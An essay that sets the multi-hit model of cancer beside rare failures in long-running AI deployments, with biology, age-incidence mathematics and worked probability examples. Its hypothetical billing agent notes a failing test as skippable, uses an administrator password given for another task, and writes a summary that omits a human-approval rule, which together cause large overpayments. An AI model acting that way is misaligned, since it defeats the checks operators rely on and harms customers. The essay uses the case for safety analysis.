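# The multi-hit model of cancer as a model of rare failures in long-running AI systems

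## How cancer develops through driver and passenger mutations

Most cancers arise when a few mutations, called drivers, accumulate in one line of cells. No driver is sufficient alone, and the cells also carry many other mutations, called passengers, that make no difference. The question is whether serious failures in AI systems that run for days or months arise in the same way, from a few departures from intended behavior that would each be harmless alone. Little has been published on this comparison, so most of the links drawn here are inferences.

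### Mutations, clones and two kinds of cancer gene

A human body grows from one fertilised egg by cell division. Before a cell divides, it copies its DNA, the long molecule that carries its genes, and makes a few mistakes. Sunlight and tobacco smoke cause other changes to DNA. A lasting change to a cell's DNA is called a mutation. A germline mutation arises in an egg or sperm cell, so every cell of the resulting child carries it. A somatic mutation arises in a single cell after conception, and only that cell and its descendants carry it. All the cells descended from one cell form a clone and share its mutations.

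A tumour is, roughly, a clone that has outgrown its surroundings. It is benign while it stays in the tissue where it began and malignant once it invades neighbouring tissue. A malignant tumour can then metastasise, or spread to distant organs.

Most mutations have no effect on how a cell grows. Only about 1.5% of human DNA codes for proteins, and many mutations in that part leave the protein working or alter one the cell can do without. The mutations that matter for cancer mostly fall in two kinds of gene. An oncogene normally helps control cell division, but speeds up growth once a mutation has activated it. A tumour suppressor gene normally restrains growth, and a mutation that disables it removes that restraint. According to *When DNA Mutations Interplay with Cellular Proliferation*, a history of theories of cancer, biologists first used "tumour suppressor" for genes whose mutation predisposes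 a person to cancer, an idea that goes back to Harris in 1969, and "oncogene" for genes involved in cell proliferation, with a gene sequence from a chicken tumour virus as the leading example in 1976.

Oncogenes and tumour suppressor genes differ in how many mutations it takes to do damage. Human cells carry two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent. An overactive oncogene has its effect even when the other copy is normal, so one mutation can be enough. When a mutation disables one copy of a tumour suppressor, the other copy usually still works, and the cell has to lose that one as well.

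### Two hits in retinoblastoma

Retinoblastoma is a tumour of the developing retina that affects about five in every 100,000 children, usually before the age of five. Some cases are inherited and others are not. Drawing on 48 cases and published reports, Knudson (1971) proposed in *Mutation and cancer* that both forms require two mutations. In the inherited form, a child receives one mutation through the egg or sperm, and a tumour requires only one more, in a retinal cell. In the non-inherited form, both mutations must occur in somatic cells. Each mutation came to be called a hit, meaning one of several changes that must all occur before the harmful outcome can follow.

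In 1971, nobody had identified the gene or could sequence it, so Knudson had to infer the number of events from how many tumours the children had and when doctors found them.

Children who inherit the mutation carry it in every cell of both retinas, yet only a few of those cells become tumours, and occasionally a carrier gets no tumour at all. The inherited mutation is therefore not enough to cause a tumour. If the only other requirement is a single rare event that strikes retinal cells at random, the number of tumours per carrier should follow the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. With a mean of *m*, the chance of exactly *n* tumours is e^(−m) · m^n / n!. Knudson found a good fit with a mean of three, which implies that e^(−3), or about 5%, of carriers get no tumour. If each tumour is equally likely to be in either eye, the same mean gives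 1.5 tumours per eye on average, so about 60% of carriers should get tumours in both eyes and about 35% in only one.

The other half of the argument concerns age, and Knudson (1989) reviewed it in *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers*. When the share of eventual patients who are still undiagnosed is plotted on a logarithmic scale against age, a single event with a constant rate produces a straight line, because it removes the same fraction of the remaining children every month. The data for children with tumours in both eyes, virtually all of whom carry a germline mutation, followed a straight line. The data for children with one affected eye, most of whom do not carry one, followed the sort of curve that two successive events produce, with few diagnoses early on, because hardly any cells have had the first hit, and a steeper decline later. The two-eyed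 form is still diagnosed earlier, at a mean age of 15 months compared with 24 months for the one-eyed form, according to GeneReviews' *Retinoblastoma*, an entry in an online reference work on genetic diseases.

In 1978 Hethcote and Knudson estimated how often these mutations occur. A developing retina goes through roughly ten million cell divisions, and children who inherit one mutation develop about three tumours on average, which implies a mutation rate of the order of one in a million per division. A child without the inherited mutation needs two mutations in the same line of cells to develop a tumour. For these children, the same equations give an expected number of tumours between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, in line with what doctors observe. Inheriting the first mutation in every cell therefore raises the expected number of tumours by a factor of tens or hundreds of thousands.

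*Whose hypothesis?* (2002), a history of the two-hit hypothesis, points out that common accounts of it are often wrong, and they differ enormously on what the hypothesis claims. Knudson's 1971 argument established a count of two events. Comings proposed in 1973 that these events knock out the two copies of the same gene, and Knudson developed that proposal in 1978.

*The RB1 Story* (Berry, Polski and colleagues, 2019) recounts how laboratories then confirmed it. In 1983 Godbout and colleagues studied six patients whose two copies of a marker gene, close to the suspected site on chromosome 13, differed. The patients' normal cells produced both versions of the marker, but in four of the six the tumour produced only one, which suggested that the tumour cells had lost that stretch of one chromosome. A few years later researchers isolated the gene, now called *RB1*. Its protein blocks a cell from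 moving on to copy its DNA, and a cell that has lost both copies of the gene no longer has that block.

Retinoblastoma also has a one-hit form. In 2013 researchers recognised a rare and aggressive type in which both copies of *RB1* are normal and many extra copies of an oncogene, *MYCN*, drive the tumour. In ordinary cases, further genetic changes follow the loss of *RB1*, in an order that Berry and colleagues describe as still poorly understood. Knudson's two-event model allows for these changes. It holds that only two events are rate-limiting, and that a tumour cell may well have picked up other mutations that improve its growth.

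### From small adenoma to carcinoma

Tumours of the colon and rectum show the steps more directly, because surgeons remove them at every size. Most malignant tumours (carcinomas) grow out of benign ones (adenomas). Vogelstein and colleagues (1988), in *Genetic alterations during colorectal-tumor development*, searched 80 adenoma specimens and 92 carcinoma specimens for four alterations: mutations in the *ras* genes (a small family of oncogenes that includes *KRAS*) and losses of material from chromosomes 5, 17 and 18. Half of the adenoma specimens came from seven patients with familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which the colon fills with polyps.

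| Alteration | Earlier adenomas | Advanced adenomas | Carcinomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ras* mutation | 9% (under 1 cm) | 58% (over 1 cm) | 47% |
| Loss on chromosome 5 (patients without polyposis) | 29% of all adenomas | 29% of all adenomas | 35% |
| Loss on chromosome 18 | 11–13% | 47% | 73% |
| Loss on the short arm of chromosome 17 | seldom | seldom | 75% |

Two years later, Fearon and Vogelstein (1990), in *A genetic model for colorectal tumorigenesis*, used these percentages to propose a sequence of genetic changes that textbooks still print. The present version begins with the loss of *APC*, a tumour suppressor gene on chromosome 5. The APC protein belongs to a complex that breaks down β-catenin, a protein that passes on a signal to divide. Without APC, β-catenin builds up, the cells multiply, and a small adenoma forms.

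A mutation that activates *KRAS* then helps the adenoma grow larger. *KRAS in Colorectal Cancer* explains that this mutation keeps the growth signal on and prevents cell death, but does not directly cause malignancy. The loss of part of chromosome 18 typically comes next. *Genomic Instability and Colon Carcinogenesis* places this loss between the intermediate and late adenoma, together with the loss of the gene *DCC* ("deleted in colon cancer"). More recent accounts add a second gene in the region, *SMAD4*. The loss of *TP53*, on chromosome 17, usually comes last and accompanies the change from late adenoma to carcinoma. Its protein, p53, normally stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing or kills them.

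Fearon and Vogelstein described a less strict sequence than the diagrams show. They wrote that the changes often follow a preferred order, but that their total accumulation determines how the tumour behaves. A malignant tumour, in their account, needs mutations in at least four to five genes, and a benign one needs fewer. They also noted that some damaged tumour suppressor genes seem to affect a cell while a normal copy is still in place, so the rule that both copies must be lost has exceptions.

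Later work supports their caution about order. *IBD-related inflammatory memory and colorectal cancer* describes how, in people with long-standing bowel inflammation, *TP53* mutations can appear before the inflamed tissue looks precancerous, while changes in *APC* tend to come later and less often than in other patients.

The 1988 percentages come largely from tumours in different people, so they show that carcinomas have more alterations than adenomas but only suggest that an adenoma becomes a carcinoma by gaining one. *Malignant transformation and genetic alterations are uncoupled in early colorectal cancer progression* compared 34 early carcinomas with the adenomas from which they had grown. It found no driver mutation specific to the carcinoma in almost half of the pairs. Where it did find one, it was commonly a *TP53* mutation or an extra copy of chromosome 20. Yet 40% of the high-grade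 adenomas shared *TP53* mutations with their carcinomas, and 50% shared the chromosome 20 gains. A cell can apparently have every driver that sequencing detects and still be part of a benign tumour. The evidence that alterations accumulate is good, but the evidence that one last mutation makes the tumour malignant is much weaker, at least for this step and with current detection methods.

### About 140 driver genes

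By the early 2010s, the cost of sequencing all of a tumour's protein-coding genes had fallen about a hundredfold, and laboratories had sequenced thousands of tumours this way. In *Cancer genome landscapes*, Vogelstein and colleagues (2013) summarised the results using the by then standard distinction between driver and passenger mutations. A driver mutation gives a cell a growth advantage over its neighbours, while a passenger mutation is present in a tumour but gave its cells no such advantage. Vogelstein and colleagues counted about 140 genes in which a mutation can drive a tumour, and found that a typical tumour contains two to eight driver mutations, with the rest being passengers.

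The count of driver genes is based on 3,284 tumours and nearly 295,000 mutations. It includes 125 genes identified by the pattern of small DNA sequence changes across many tumours, of which 71 are tumour suppressors and 54 are oncogenes. It also includes another 13 genes that are repeatedly multiplied or deleted as a whole in tumours.

The "landscape" of the title is a map of genes in which height represents how often tumours carry a mutation in each gene. A few genes, including *TP53* and *KRAS*, are "mountains", mutated in a high percentage of tumours. Many more are "hills", mutated only occasionally. The catalogue of mountains seemed nearly complete, because studies of new tumour types kept finding the same ones. When a gene is mutated in only a few tumours, it is hard to tell whether it is a weak driver or was mutated by chance. Two breast cancers may each carry several dozen mutations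 but share only a few mutated genes, nearly always drivers.

Total counts vary far more between types of tumour than driver counts do. The figures below are for small mutations that alter a protein.

| Type of tumour | Typical number per tumour | Main reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood tumours and leukaemias | about 10 | the original cell had divided relatively few times |
| Colon, breast, brain, pancreas | 33 to 66 | ordinary copying errors over a lifetime |
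| Melanoma and lung | about 200 | ultraviolet light, cigarette smoke |
| Tumours with defective DNA repair | up to thousands | copying errors go uncorrected |

Since a tumour has two to eight drivers, nearly all of this variation is in passengers. Many passengers are also older than the tumour. In tissues that renew themselves, such as the lining of the gut, more than half of a tumour's mutations arose in normal dividing cells before the tumour formed. A colorectal tumour in a 90-year-old has nearly twice as many mutations as one in a 45-year-old that looks the same under the microscope, because the extra mutations accumulated as the patient aged. Passengers make up more than 99.9% of all types of alteration across the whole genome.

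Studies of how cancer rates climb with age had suggested that solid tumours need five to eight hits, but sequencing often found fewer mutated driver genes. It often found three to six in the common adult cancers, only one or two in some of those tumours, and between none and two in medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour. Sequencing misses some driver mutations. In one set of pancreatic cancers, it detected 159 of the 251 that researchers expected from other methods, a miss rate of 37%. Other hits may lie outside the protein-coding genes, or may be epigenetic changes, which alter how active a gene is without altering its sequence. Counting genes can also understate the number of hits, because the loss of both copies of *RB1* is two hits but only one driver gene. Some tumours may also need fewer steps than the age studies implied, which the 2013 figures cannot rule out.

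The known driver genes all belong to one or more of 12 signalling pathways, chains of proteins that pass a message along inside the cell. These pathways serve three core processes: cell fate, cell survival and genome maintenance. Cell fate is the choice between dividing further and maturing into a specialised cell that will stop dividing. Loss of *APC*, a gene in this group, keeps cells dividing. Cell survival is the ability to keep growing where nutrients and growth signals are scarce, and mutations in *KRAS* contribute to it. Genome maintenance is the repair of DNA and the destruction of cells with too much damage, and its best-known gene is *TP53*. Some mutations in this group act indirectly, by raising the rate at which a cell acquires further mutations, including drivers.

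Tumours with different mutations can therefore have the same fault. One lung cancer may carry a mutation in *EGFR*, a receptor that picks up a growth signal at the cell's surface, and another in *KRAS*, which relays that signal. A third may have a mutation in *NF1*, which normally shuts *KRAS* off, and a fourth in *BRAF*, the next step in the pathway after *KRAS*. Each mutation is enough to keep the pathway running, and a tumour seldom has two of them. A gene-by-gene comparison of the four tumours would show little in common.

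### Growth advantage, not harm

A driver mutation is defined by its effect on cell growth, regardless of whether it causes harm. It increases the difference between the rate at which cells of a given kind arise and the rate at which they die. In healthy adult tissue this difference is zero. A typical driver mutation raises it by only about 0.4%, but over many years the clone grows to billions of cells.

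A mutation can therefore be a driver and do the patient no harm for decades. The loss of *APC* that starts a small adenoma is a driver, though the adenoma is benign and a doctor can remove it. Most people who die of cancer die of metastases, yet by 2013, after intensive searching, researchers had found no mutation that consistently separates cancers that spread from cancers that have not yet done so. Metastasis may have no driver of its own. Chance could explain why a cancer spreads, since a large tumour sheds millions of cells into the blood every day and a very few of them lodge somewhere they can grow.

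A mutation counts as a passenger if it did not help the cell to multiply, but it can still have other effects. Many passengers produce abnormal proteins, some of which the immune system can recognise as foreign, and researchers have tried to develop vaccines that target these proteins.

Whether a mutation is a driver or a passenger depends on the specific change and what it did for the cell in which it occurred, so knowing which gene it is in isn't enough to classify it. In *APC*, one of the most important cancer genes known, mutations that cut the protein short within roughly its first 1,600 amino acids are drivers. Mutations that cut it short further along, or that swap one amino acid for another, are passengers.

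### A long-running AI deployment

A long-running deployment is an AI system that acts for days or longer while keeping state such as context, memory files or changes to its surroundings. The system is built around a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they usually stay fixed during deployment, so any changes that build up are in the state rather than the model.

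The model works in a loop. A controlling program sends it a text, and the model returns another, which may include a request to use a tool, such as running a command, editing a file, searching a database or sending a message. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Over several weeks, the loop may repeat many thousands of times.

The model's context is the text it receives at each turn. It holds the operators' instructions and a record of recent work, and it has a maximum length. When it fills up, the program drops the older parts or replaces them with a summary, which the model itself often writes. A mistake in the summary then stays in the context after the material that would have exposed it is gone. Memory means files or databases that outlast any one context and that the model can consult later. Permissions determine which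 tools the system may use, what it may use them on, and whether a person has to approve first. They can change along the way, for instance when an engineer grants wider access for one urgent job and forgets to withdraw it. The system's surroundings include the code, records and messages that it has altered and will encounter again.

A deviation is a single departure of an AI system from what its operators intended, whether or not it causes harm. Suppose a company has an AI system maintain its billing software for a month. On the third day, a test fails and the system can't find the cause, so it writes in its memory file that the test is unreliable and may be skipped. On the ninth day, it uses an administrator's password that someone had supplied for a different task. On the fifteenth day, it writes a summary that leaves out the rule that large refunds need a person's approval. These are three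 deviations, and so far no customer has lost money.

The term covers both plain errors and workarounds that look deliberate, whether or not the system has aims of its own. It excludes bad results that follow from doing exactly what the operators wanted, because those are the operators' fault. A power cut or a malicious message from outside doesn't count either, unless the system responds in a way its operators would not have wanted.

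Operators rarely write down everything they intend, so some cases under this definition will be open to argument. It is also unclear how to count deviations. If the system skips the test forty times because of one note, that could be one deviation or forty-one. Biologists count an inherited mutation once, however many cells carry it, so the natural parallel is to count the note once and treat the skipped tests as its consequences. This choice suits the comparison with cancer, but someone auditing such systems for other purposes might reasonably count each skipped test.

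In the proposed analogy, a driver corresponds to a decisive deviation, whose removal would have made the failure much less likely. A passenger corresponds to a harmless deviation, whose removal would have left the chance of failure about the same. These definitions classify deviations by their effect on the failure, whereas the biological ones classify mutations by their effect on cell growth. The forgotten refund rule could therefore be decisive even if it never spread to another file or system.

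## The multi-hit view of AI failures and its arithmetic

Suppose that in its fourth week, the billing system in the example introduces an error into the code that calculates refunds and pays several hundred customers ten times what the company owes them. The test the system was skipping would have caught the error. Without the administrator's password, the system could have prepared the payments but not sent them. If its summary had still contained the rule about large refunds, the system would have asked a person before sending the first one. The failure needed all three deviations, and each had been in place for more than a week without causing damage.

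On the multi-hit view, serious failures of long-running AI systems typically happen when enough deviations accumulate in the same run, which is one deployment from a clean start until it ends or someone resets it. The system has several safeguards, and each deviation gets past only one of them. Each deviation looks harmless when it occurs because the other safeguards still work, so an engineer who noticed one and decided it could wait would usually be right.

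AI developers layer several safeguards because every single technique has limitations, and when one fails the others may still prevent harm, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If the layers work, a lone deviation should not cause harm. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay on accidents, argues more generally that a catastrophe requires small, apparently innocuous failures to combine, and that each is necessary but only the combination is enough. It adds that opportunities for failure far outnumber accidents, because designed safety components block most sequences early and operators usually stop the rest.

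The failures that remain after testing can also be expected to include combinations of faults. A fault that can cause a disaster alone tends to do so early, often in a test, and engineers then fix it or add a safeguard. A combination of rare faults seldom turns up in a short test. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, observed that many high-risk technologies had become largely proof against single failures of a person or component. Applying this to AI is a somewhat shaky inference, because nuclear plants run for decades on much the same design, while developers replace AI models every few months and so have less time to find the faults that are dangerous alone.

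### What corresponds to what

No published work appears to set out the comparison with cancer part by part. The table gives one way to do it.

| Cancer | Long-running AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Line of cells | One run, with the context, memory, permissions and altered files that it carries forward |
| Mutation | Deviation that leaves a trace in that state |
| Driver mutation | Decisive deviation |
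| Passenger mutation | Harmless deviation |
| Malignant tumour | Serious failure |
| Age | Hours since the run last started clean |
| Inherited mutation | Flaw present in every run from the start, such as a mistake in shared instructions |

The run, rather than the model, corresponds to the cell line because hits must occur in the same run to combine. If three companies each had one of the three billing deviations, nobody would lose money. A run's stored state carries a deviation forward much as copied DNA carries a mutation into daughter cells. A deviation that leaves no trace in that state, such as a wrong guess that the system soon corrects, cannot combine with later ones.

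Two independent safeguards, such as separate checks on the same payment, protect a company roughly as the two copies of a tumour suppressor gene protect a cell. The table fits drivers less well, because biologists define them by their effect on growth rather than by the harm they do.

Writers on AI have mostly used cancer for ideas other than the multi-hit model. Informal essays tend to use it as an image of parts that stop cooperating with the whole, and at least one writer has borrowed from the study of cancer rates to ask how an AI agent's risk changes over a long task. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) describes cancer cells as disconnecting from the electrical and chemical signals that coordinate a tissue, and looks for useful engineering ideas in their behaviour. Wu, Ying and colleagues, from a Tencent laboratory, come closest to the multi-hit model's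 vocabulary. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they call an AI agent's first spontaneous departure from safe behaviour an "accidental mutation", and they specify that the model's weights stay fixed when it happens. But they model what follows as an epidemic, in which one agent's unsafe strategy spreads to others. A single mutation can start that process, whereas a multi-hit failure needs several in the same run.

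### Resident pathogens

The idea that accidents need several causes is much older than current AI, and its best-known version mentions cancer. Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors with an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, which are decisions whose damage lies dormant until something else triggers it. Control room staff and ships' crews usually commit active failures, while designers, managers and maintenance staff are the most likely sources of latent ones. Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that live in the body and cause disease only in combination with stress or some other outside factor. Like "cancers and cardiovascular disorders", he wrote, accidents in well-defended systems have no single cause but come from several factors, each "necessary but singly insufficient".

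That is the multi-hit claim applied to accidents, with cancer as an example. Reason made the comparison with cancer in only one sentence, which also mentions heart disease. He did not write about mutations or separate drivers from passengers. The pathogen picture has no clear place for passengers, because Reason assumed that an accident becomes more likely as the total number of latent failures in the system grows, since some set of them is then more likely to meet the right trigger.

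The evidence in the 1990 paper came partly from disasters. At Chernobyl, the plan for a test required operators to switch off the emergency cooling system, and they later removed the reactor's remaining defences to keep the test going. The billing system did something similar when it wrote a note to skip an inconvenient test. In both cases a safeguard interfered with the task, and turning it off seemed sensible at the time.

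Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, of 180 reports of significant events in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes, of which operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the others began in maintenance or in management decisions. That is about two root causes per event, which fits the idea of combined causes but doesn't test it. A test would have to show that removing any one of an event's causes would have prevented it.

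Reason called the metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and its terms "unacceptably vague". The metaphor would be of little use if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident. Reason thought that safety specialists needed general indicators of a system's health, comparable to a blood pressure reading, and evidence that those indicators predicted accidents in many kinds of system. Decisive deviations present the same difficulty, because the three that mattered are much harder to identify on the fifteenth day than after the refunds have gone wrong.

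In the 1990 paper, Reason drew an organisation as a series of planes, one behind another, with the defences last. His later version became known as the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the model to AI developers, with slices such as safety culture, information security and the detection of unusual behaviour.

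Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a simple calculation of what layers can achieve. A single safety technique with a 1% chance of failing leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that they fail independently and that harm requires all ten to fail. Each technique is ten times worse than the single one, and the combination is a hundred million times better. (With perfectly correlated failures, the risk would stay at 10%.)

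Dung and Mai's calculation gives each safeguard a fixed chance of failing, however long the system has been running. But in a long run, deviations can disable safeguards one by one, and each stays disabled until somebody notices. The chance that any given safeguard is down therefore rises as the run goes on. Cancer researchers have had a formula for this situation since the 1950s.

### From the number of hits to the risk at each age

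*A New Theory on the Cancer-inducing Mechanism* (Nordling, 1953) explains the pattern in words. If one mutation were enough to cause cancer, the disease should be about equally common at every adult age, because the mutation is as likely in one year as in the next. If two were necessary, cancer should increase in direct proportion to age, because the number of cells that already have one mutation does too. If three were necessary, cancer should increase with the square of age, if four, with the cube, and so on.

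Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, gave a short proof. Suppose that a failure requires *k* hits in one particular order, and that hit number *i* occurs at a constant rate *r*ᵢ per hour. If the hits are rare, the chance that hit *i* has occurred by time *t* is close to *r*ᵢ*t*. The chance that all of the first *k* − 1 hits have occurred, in any order, is then the product of their separate chances:

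*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ₋₁ × *t*^(*k*−1)

Those *k* − 1 hits could have come in (*k* − 1)! different orders. (The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6.) Each hit is equally likely to fall at any moment up to *t*, so all the orders are equally likely, and only one of them counts. The product therefore has to be divided by (*k* − 1)!. The last hit then has to occur in the next short interval, which it does at rate *r*ₖ. The result is the hazard, meaning the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far:

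*h*(*t*) ≈ *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ × *t*^(*k*−1) / (*k* − 1)!

To get the figure for a whole person, Armitage and Doll multiplied this by the number of cell lines in which the hits could accumulate. A company would multiply it by the number of runs.

Everything in the formula is constant except *t*^(*k*−1), so the risk grows as time to the power *k* − 1. Engineers often describe the lifetimes of machines with the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard also follows a power of time, and the power is one less than a number called the shape. A failure that needs *k* rare hits therefore has a Weibull shape of *k*. The hazard falls with time if the shape is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the hazard of a *k*-hit failure is a straight line with a slope of *k* − 1.

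If the hits can come in any order, any of the *k* hits may be the last one. The hazard is then *k* × *r*₁ × … × *r*ₖ × *t*^(*k*−1), which is *k*! times as high as for a fixed order (six times for three hits), so order greatly affects the total number of failures. But the hazard rises with the same power of time in both cases, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether order matters.

An AI failure could plausibly require its deviations to occur in a fixed order, or it could result from the same deviations in any order. The three billing deviations would have caused the same loss in any order. The order is fixed when one deviation makes the next possible, for example when a system can delete an audit log only after it has obtained a password it should not have. Armitage and Doll assumed a fixed order. For colorectal tumours, Fearon and Vogelstein later put more weight on the accumulation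 of changes than on their order.

### The sixth-power curves

Nordling plotted cancer deaths against age for men in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Norway. On logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on straight lines with a slope of six. Cancer mortality therefore rose with the sixth power of age, so doubling a man's age multiplied his risk by about 64. Nordling took this to mean that a cancer requires about seven mutations. He counted only mutations that raised the number of cell divisions relative to the number of cells lost, which is close to the modern definition of a driver.

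Some of the data did not fit the rule. Cancer in childhood was more common than the rule predicted, which Nordling attributed to rapid cell division before birth. In several countries the death rate from cancer fell after about age 70, which would have contradicted the theory if the decline were real. But these countries also recorded many deaths as "senility", and Nordling found that counting about a quarter of those deaths as cancer restored the usual curve.

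Armitage and Doll studied deaths from separate types of cancer in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951 among people aged 25 to 74. For nine combinations of sex and site, covering cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the slopes ran from 4.97 to 6.48, which they interpreted as six or seven successive changes. Eight other combinations, including lung, breast and prostate cancer, departed from a straight line. They attributed this to changes in exposure over a lifetime. Smoking had become more common in recent generations, for instance, and hormone levels change with age. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory easier to fit to almost any curve.

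Armitage and Doll did not regard seven stages as proven. Fewer would be enough if the rate of at least one change increased with age. Other mechanisms could also produce the same curve. Coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer rose steeply with age too, though nobody supposed that all these diseases worked in the same way. Three years later, Armitage and Doll (1957) offered an alternative explanation for the same age curves in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*. Ashley (1969) reports in *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis* that Stocks explained stomach cancer in men by five mutations and about 17 years of growth before the disease became apparent. A small number of hits can produce a steep curve if cells with the first hit multiply, because there are then more cells in which the next hit can occur.

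One way round this problem is to compare people of similar age whose cells mutate at different rates. In the formula, multiplying every rate by some factor multiplies the risk by that factor to the power *k*. Doubling the mutation rate should therefore produce four times as much cancer if two hits are needed, eight times as much if three are, and 128 times as much if seven are. *Only three driver gene mutations are required* (2015) combined incidence and sequencing data to compare groups of patients who had the same type of cancer but different mutation rates. It estimated that the most common type of lung cancer and colon cancer each require three sequential driver mutations, about half the classic estimate. Vogelstein and Kinzler also concluded in a commentary, *The Path to Cancer* (2015), that changes in as few as three driver genes appear to be enough for an advanced solid tumour in an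 adult.

More recently, Yasui and Liu questioned whether an individual's risk keeps rising (*Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, 2025). They examined American patients who had already had cancer in one kidney. The rate of new cancer in the other kidney stayed very steady for decades, whatever the patient's age at the first diagnosis. If hits were still accumulating there, the rate should have climbed. Yasui and Liu suggest that a person's risk rises for a time and then levels off, once the tissue has a stable population of cells that need only one more hit. People reach this plateau at different ages, so the average risk across the population keeps rising. When Yasui and Liu fitted such a model to pancreatic cancer in women, assuming 7, 10 or 13 hits made little difference to the fit.

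The formula is mathematically sound, but these results make it hard to infer the number of hits from failure times. If an engineer fitted a Weibull curve to the failure times of AI systems and got a shape parameter of three, they could not conclude that the failures needed three hits. A constant hazard would not rule out several hits either, if most of the systems had already acquired all but one of them.

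### Three hits in ten million hours

An example with invented rates shows how much the number of hits can matter. Suppose that a failure requires three particular deviations, and that each occurs at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average. Suppose also that a company has 10,000 runs of 1,000 hours (about six weeks) each.

The chance that a given deviation has occurred by the end of a run is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The chance that all three have occurred is 0.095 cubed, or about 0.00086, so the company should expect about 8.6 failures among its 10,000 runs. If the deviations must occur in a fixed order, it should expect about 1.5 failures. The ratio of these two numbers is a little below the formula's factor of six because the formula is exact only for very small chances.

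Most runs that contain one of the three deviations needed for a serious failure still end well. Of the 10,000 runs, about 2,340 should have exactly one of the deviations, and about 250 should have two. About 950 runs should contain any particular deviation, and more than 99% of those finish without a serious failure. A reviewer who kept statistics on that deviation would find it almost always harmless, even though it is present in all of the 8.6 expected failures and preventing it would prevent them all.

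A failed run would also contain many more harmless deviations. If these occurred once every ten hours, there would be about a hundred of them alongside the three that caused the failure. A tumour similarly has a few driver mutations among many passenger mutations, although here the ratio follows entirely from the chosen rates.

Now suppose the company divides the same ten million hours into 20,000 runs of 500 hours, each starting clean. The chance of each deviation within a run falls to about 4.9%, and the expected number of failures falls from 8.6 to about 2.3. Halving the length of a run divides its chance of failure by nearly eight, but there are twice as many runs, so the total falls to roughly a quarter. The table extends the calculation to other run lengths. Its last column gives the expected number of failures if a single hit is enough to cause one, at a rate chosen to give the same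 8.6 failures with the original 1,000-hour runs.

| Ten million hours divided into | Three hits, any order | Three hits, fixed order | One hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 10,000 hours | 253 | 80 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 runs of 1,000 hours | 8.6 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| 20,000 runs of 500 hours | 2.3 | 0.4 | 8.6 |
| 100,000 runs of 100 hours | 0.1 | 0.02 | 8.6 |

Splitting the hours into shorter runs doesn't reduce the expected number of failures in the one-hit process. Its hazard is the same in the first hour as in the thousandth, so only the total number of hours matters. With three hits, moving from runs of 100 hours to runs of 10,000 hours raises the expected number of failures by a factor of about 2,500, even though the same deviations occur at the same rates.

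Short tests would almost always miss such failures. If the company tested its system with 10,000 trials of ten hours each, it would have about one chance in 100,000 of seeing even one three-hit failure. For the one-hit failure in the table, the chance would be about 8%, and running more trials could make that failure likely to appear. For the three-hit failure, making the trials longer helps much more than running more of them, because a trial ten times as long is nearly a thousand times as likely to end in failure.

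### Resets, rates and independence

These numbers depend on three assumptions, and real deployments probably violate all of them to some degree.

Splitting a run into shorter ones gives the full benefit only if every run starts clean. Restarting the program clears the model's context, but it may leave memory files, permissions and altered code in place. If only one of the three deviations, such as a permission that nobody withdrew, survives the reset halfway through, the expected number of failures is about 3.4, instead of 2.3 with a full reset. If two survive, it is about 5.6, and if all three do, it goes back to 8.6.

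A flaw present in every run from the start does more damage. It corresponds to the inherited mutation in retinoblastoma. Many of Reason's latent failures are of this kind, since a designer or manager introduced them before any accident sequence began. With one of the three hits already present in every run, the 10,000 runs of 1,000 hours should produce about 91 failures instead of 8.6. Splitting each run into two 500-hour runs would reduce this only to about 48, because the reset does not remove the built-in hit and only two more are needed.

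The next assumption is that the rate of each hit is constant. In practice, a system might make more mistakes as its memory fills with outdated notes, or fewer as its operators learn to write better instructions. Armitage and Doll showed that when the hits must occur in a fixed order, the effect of a change in one hit's rate depends on which hit it is and when the change comes. An early rise in the rate of the first hit greatly increases the later failure rate, because it leaves plenty of time for the other hits to follow. For the last hit, only its current rate affects the current failure rate.

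Armitage and Doll tested this on data about circumcision and penile cancer, assuming that the first of seven changes could occur only while the foreskin was present. For men circumcised between the ages of 6 and 16, the model predicted a risk 77% as high as that of uncircumcised men, and the estimate from patients was 67%. For those circumcised between 17 and 35, the model predicted 98%, and the estimate was 96%. There were so few patients that Armitage and Doll thought the close agreement must be largely coincidence.

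The same reasoning applies to an AI failure that needs three hits in order. In a run of 1,000 hours, the first 100 hours account for about 19% of the influence that the first hit's rate has on the hazard at the end, and the last 100 hours account for about 1%. An operator who supervises a new system loosely in its first few days and more closely later could therefore still face a higher risk of failure weeks afterwards, as long as the early deviations stay in the system's state. Armitage and Doll required each stage to be stable in this sense. If the system or its operators regularly find and undo deviations, the risk rises more slowly than the formula predicts or stops rising.

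The independence assumption affects the numbers most. Multiplying three chances of about 9.5% together is valid only if one deviation doesn't change the chances of the others. If a single cause produced all three at once, at the same rate of 0.0001 per hour, about 950 of the 10,000 runs would fail instead of 8.6, and shorter runs would not help.

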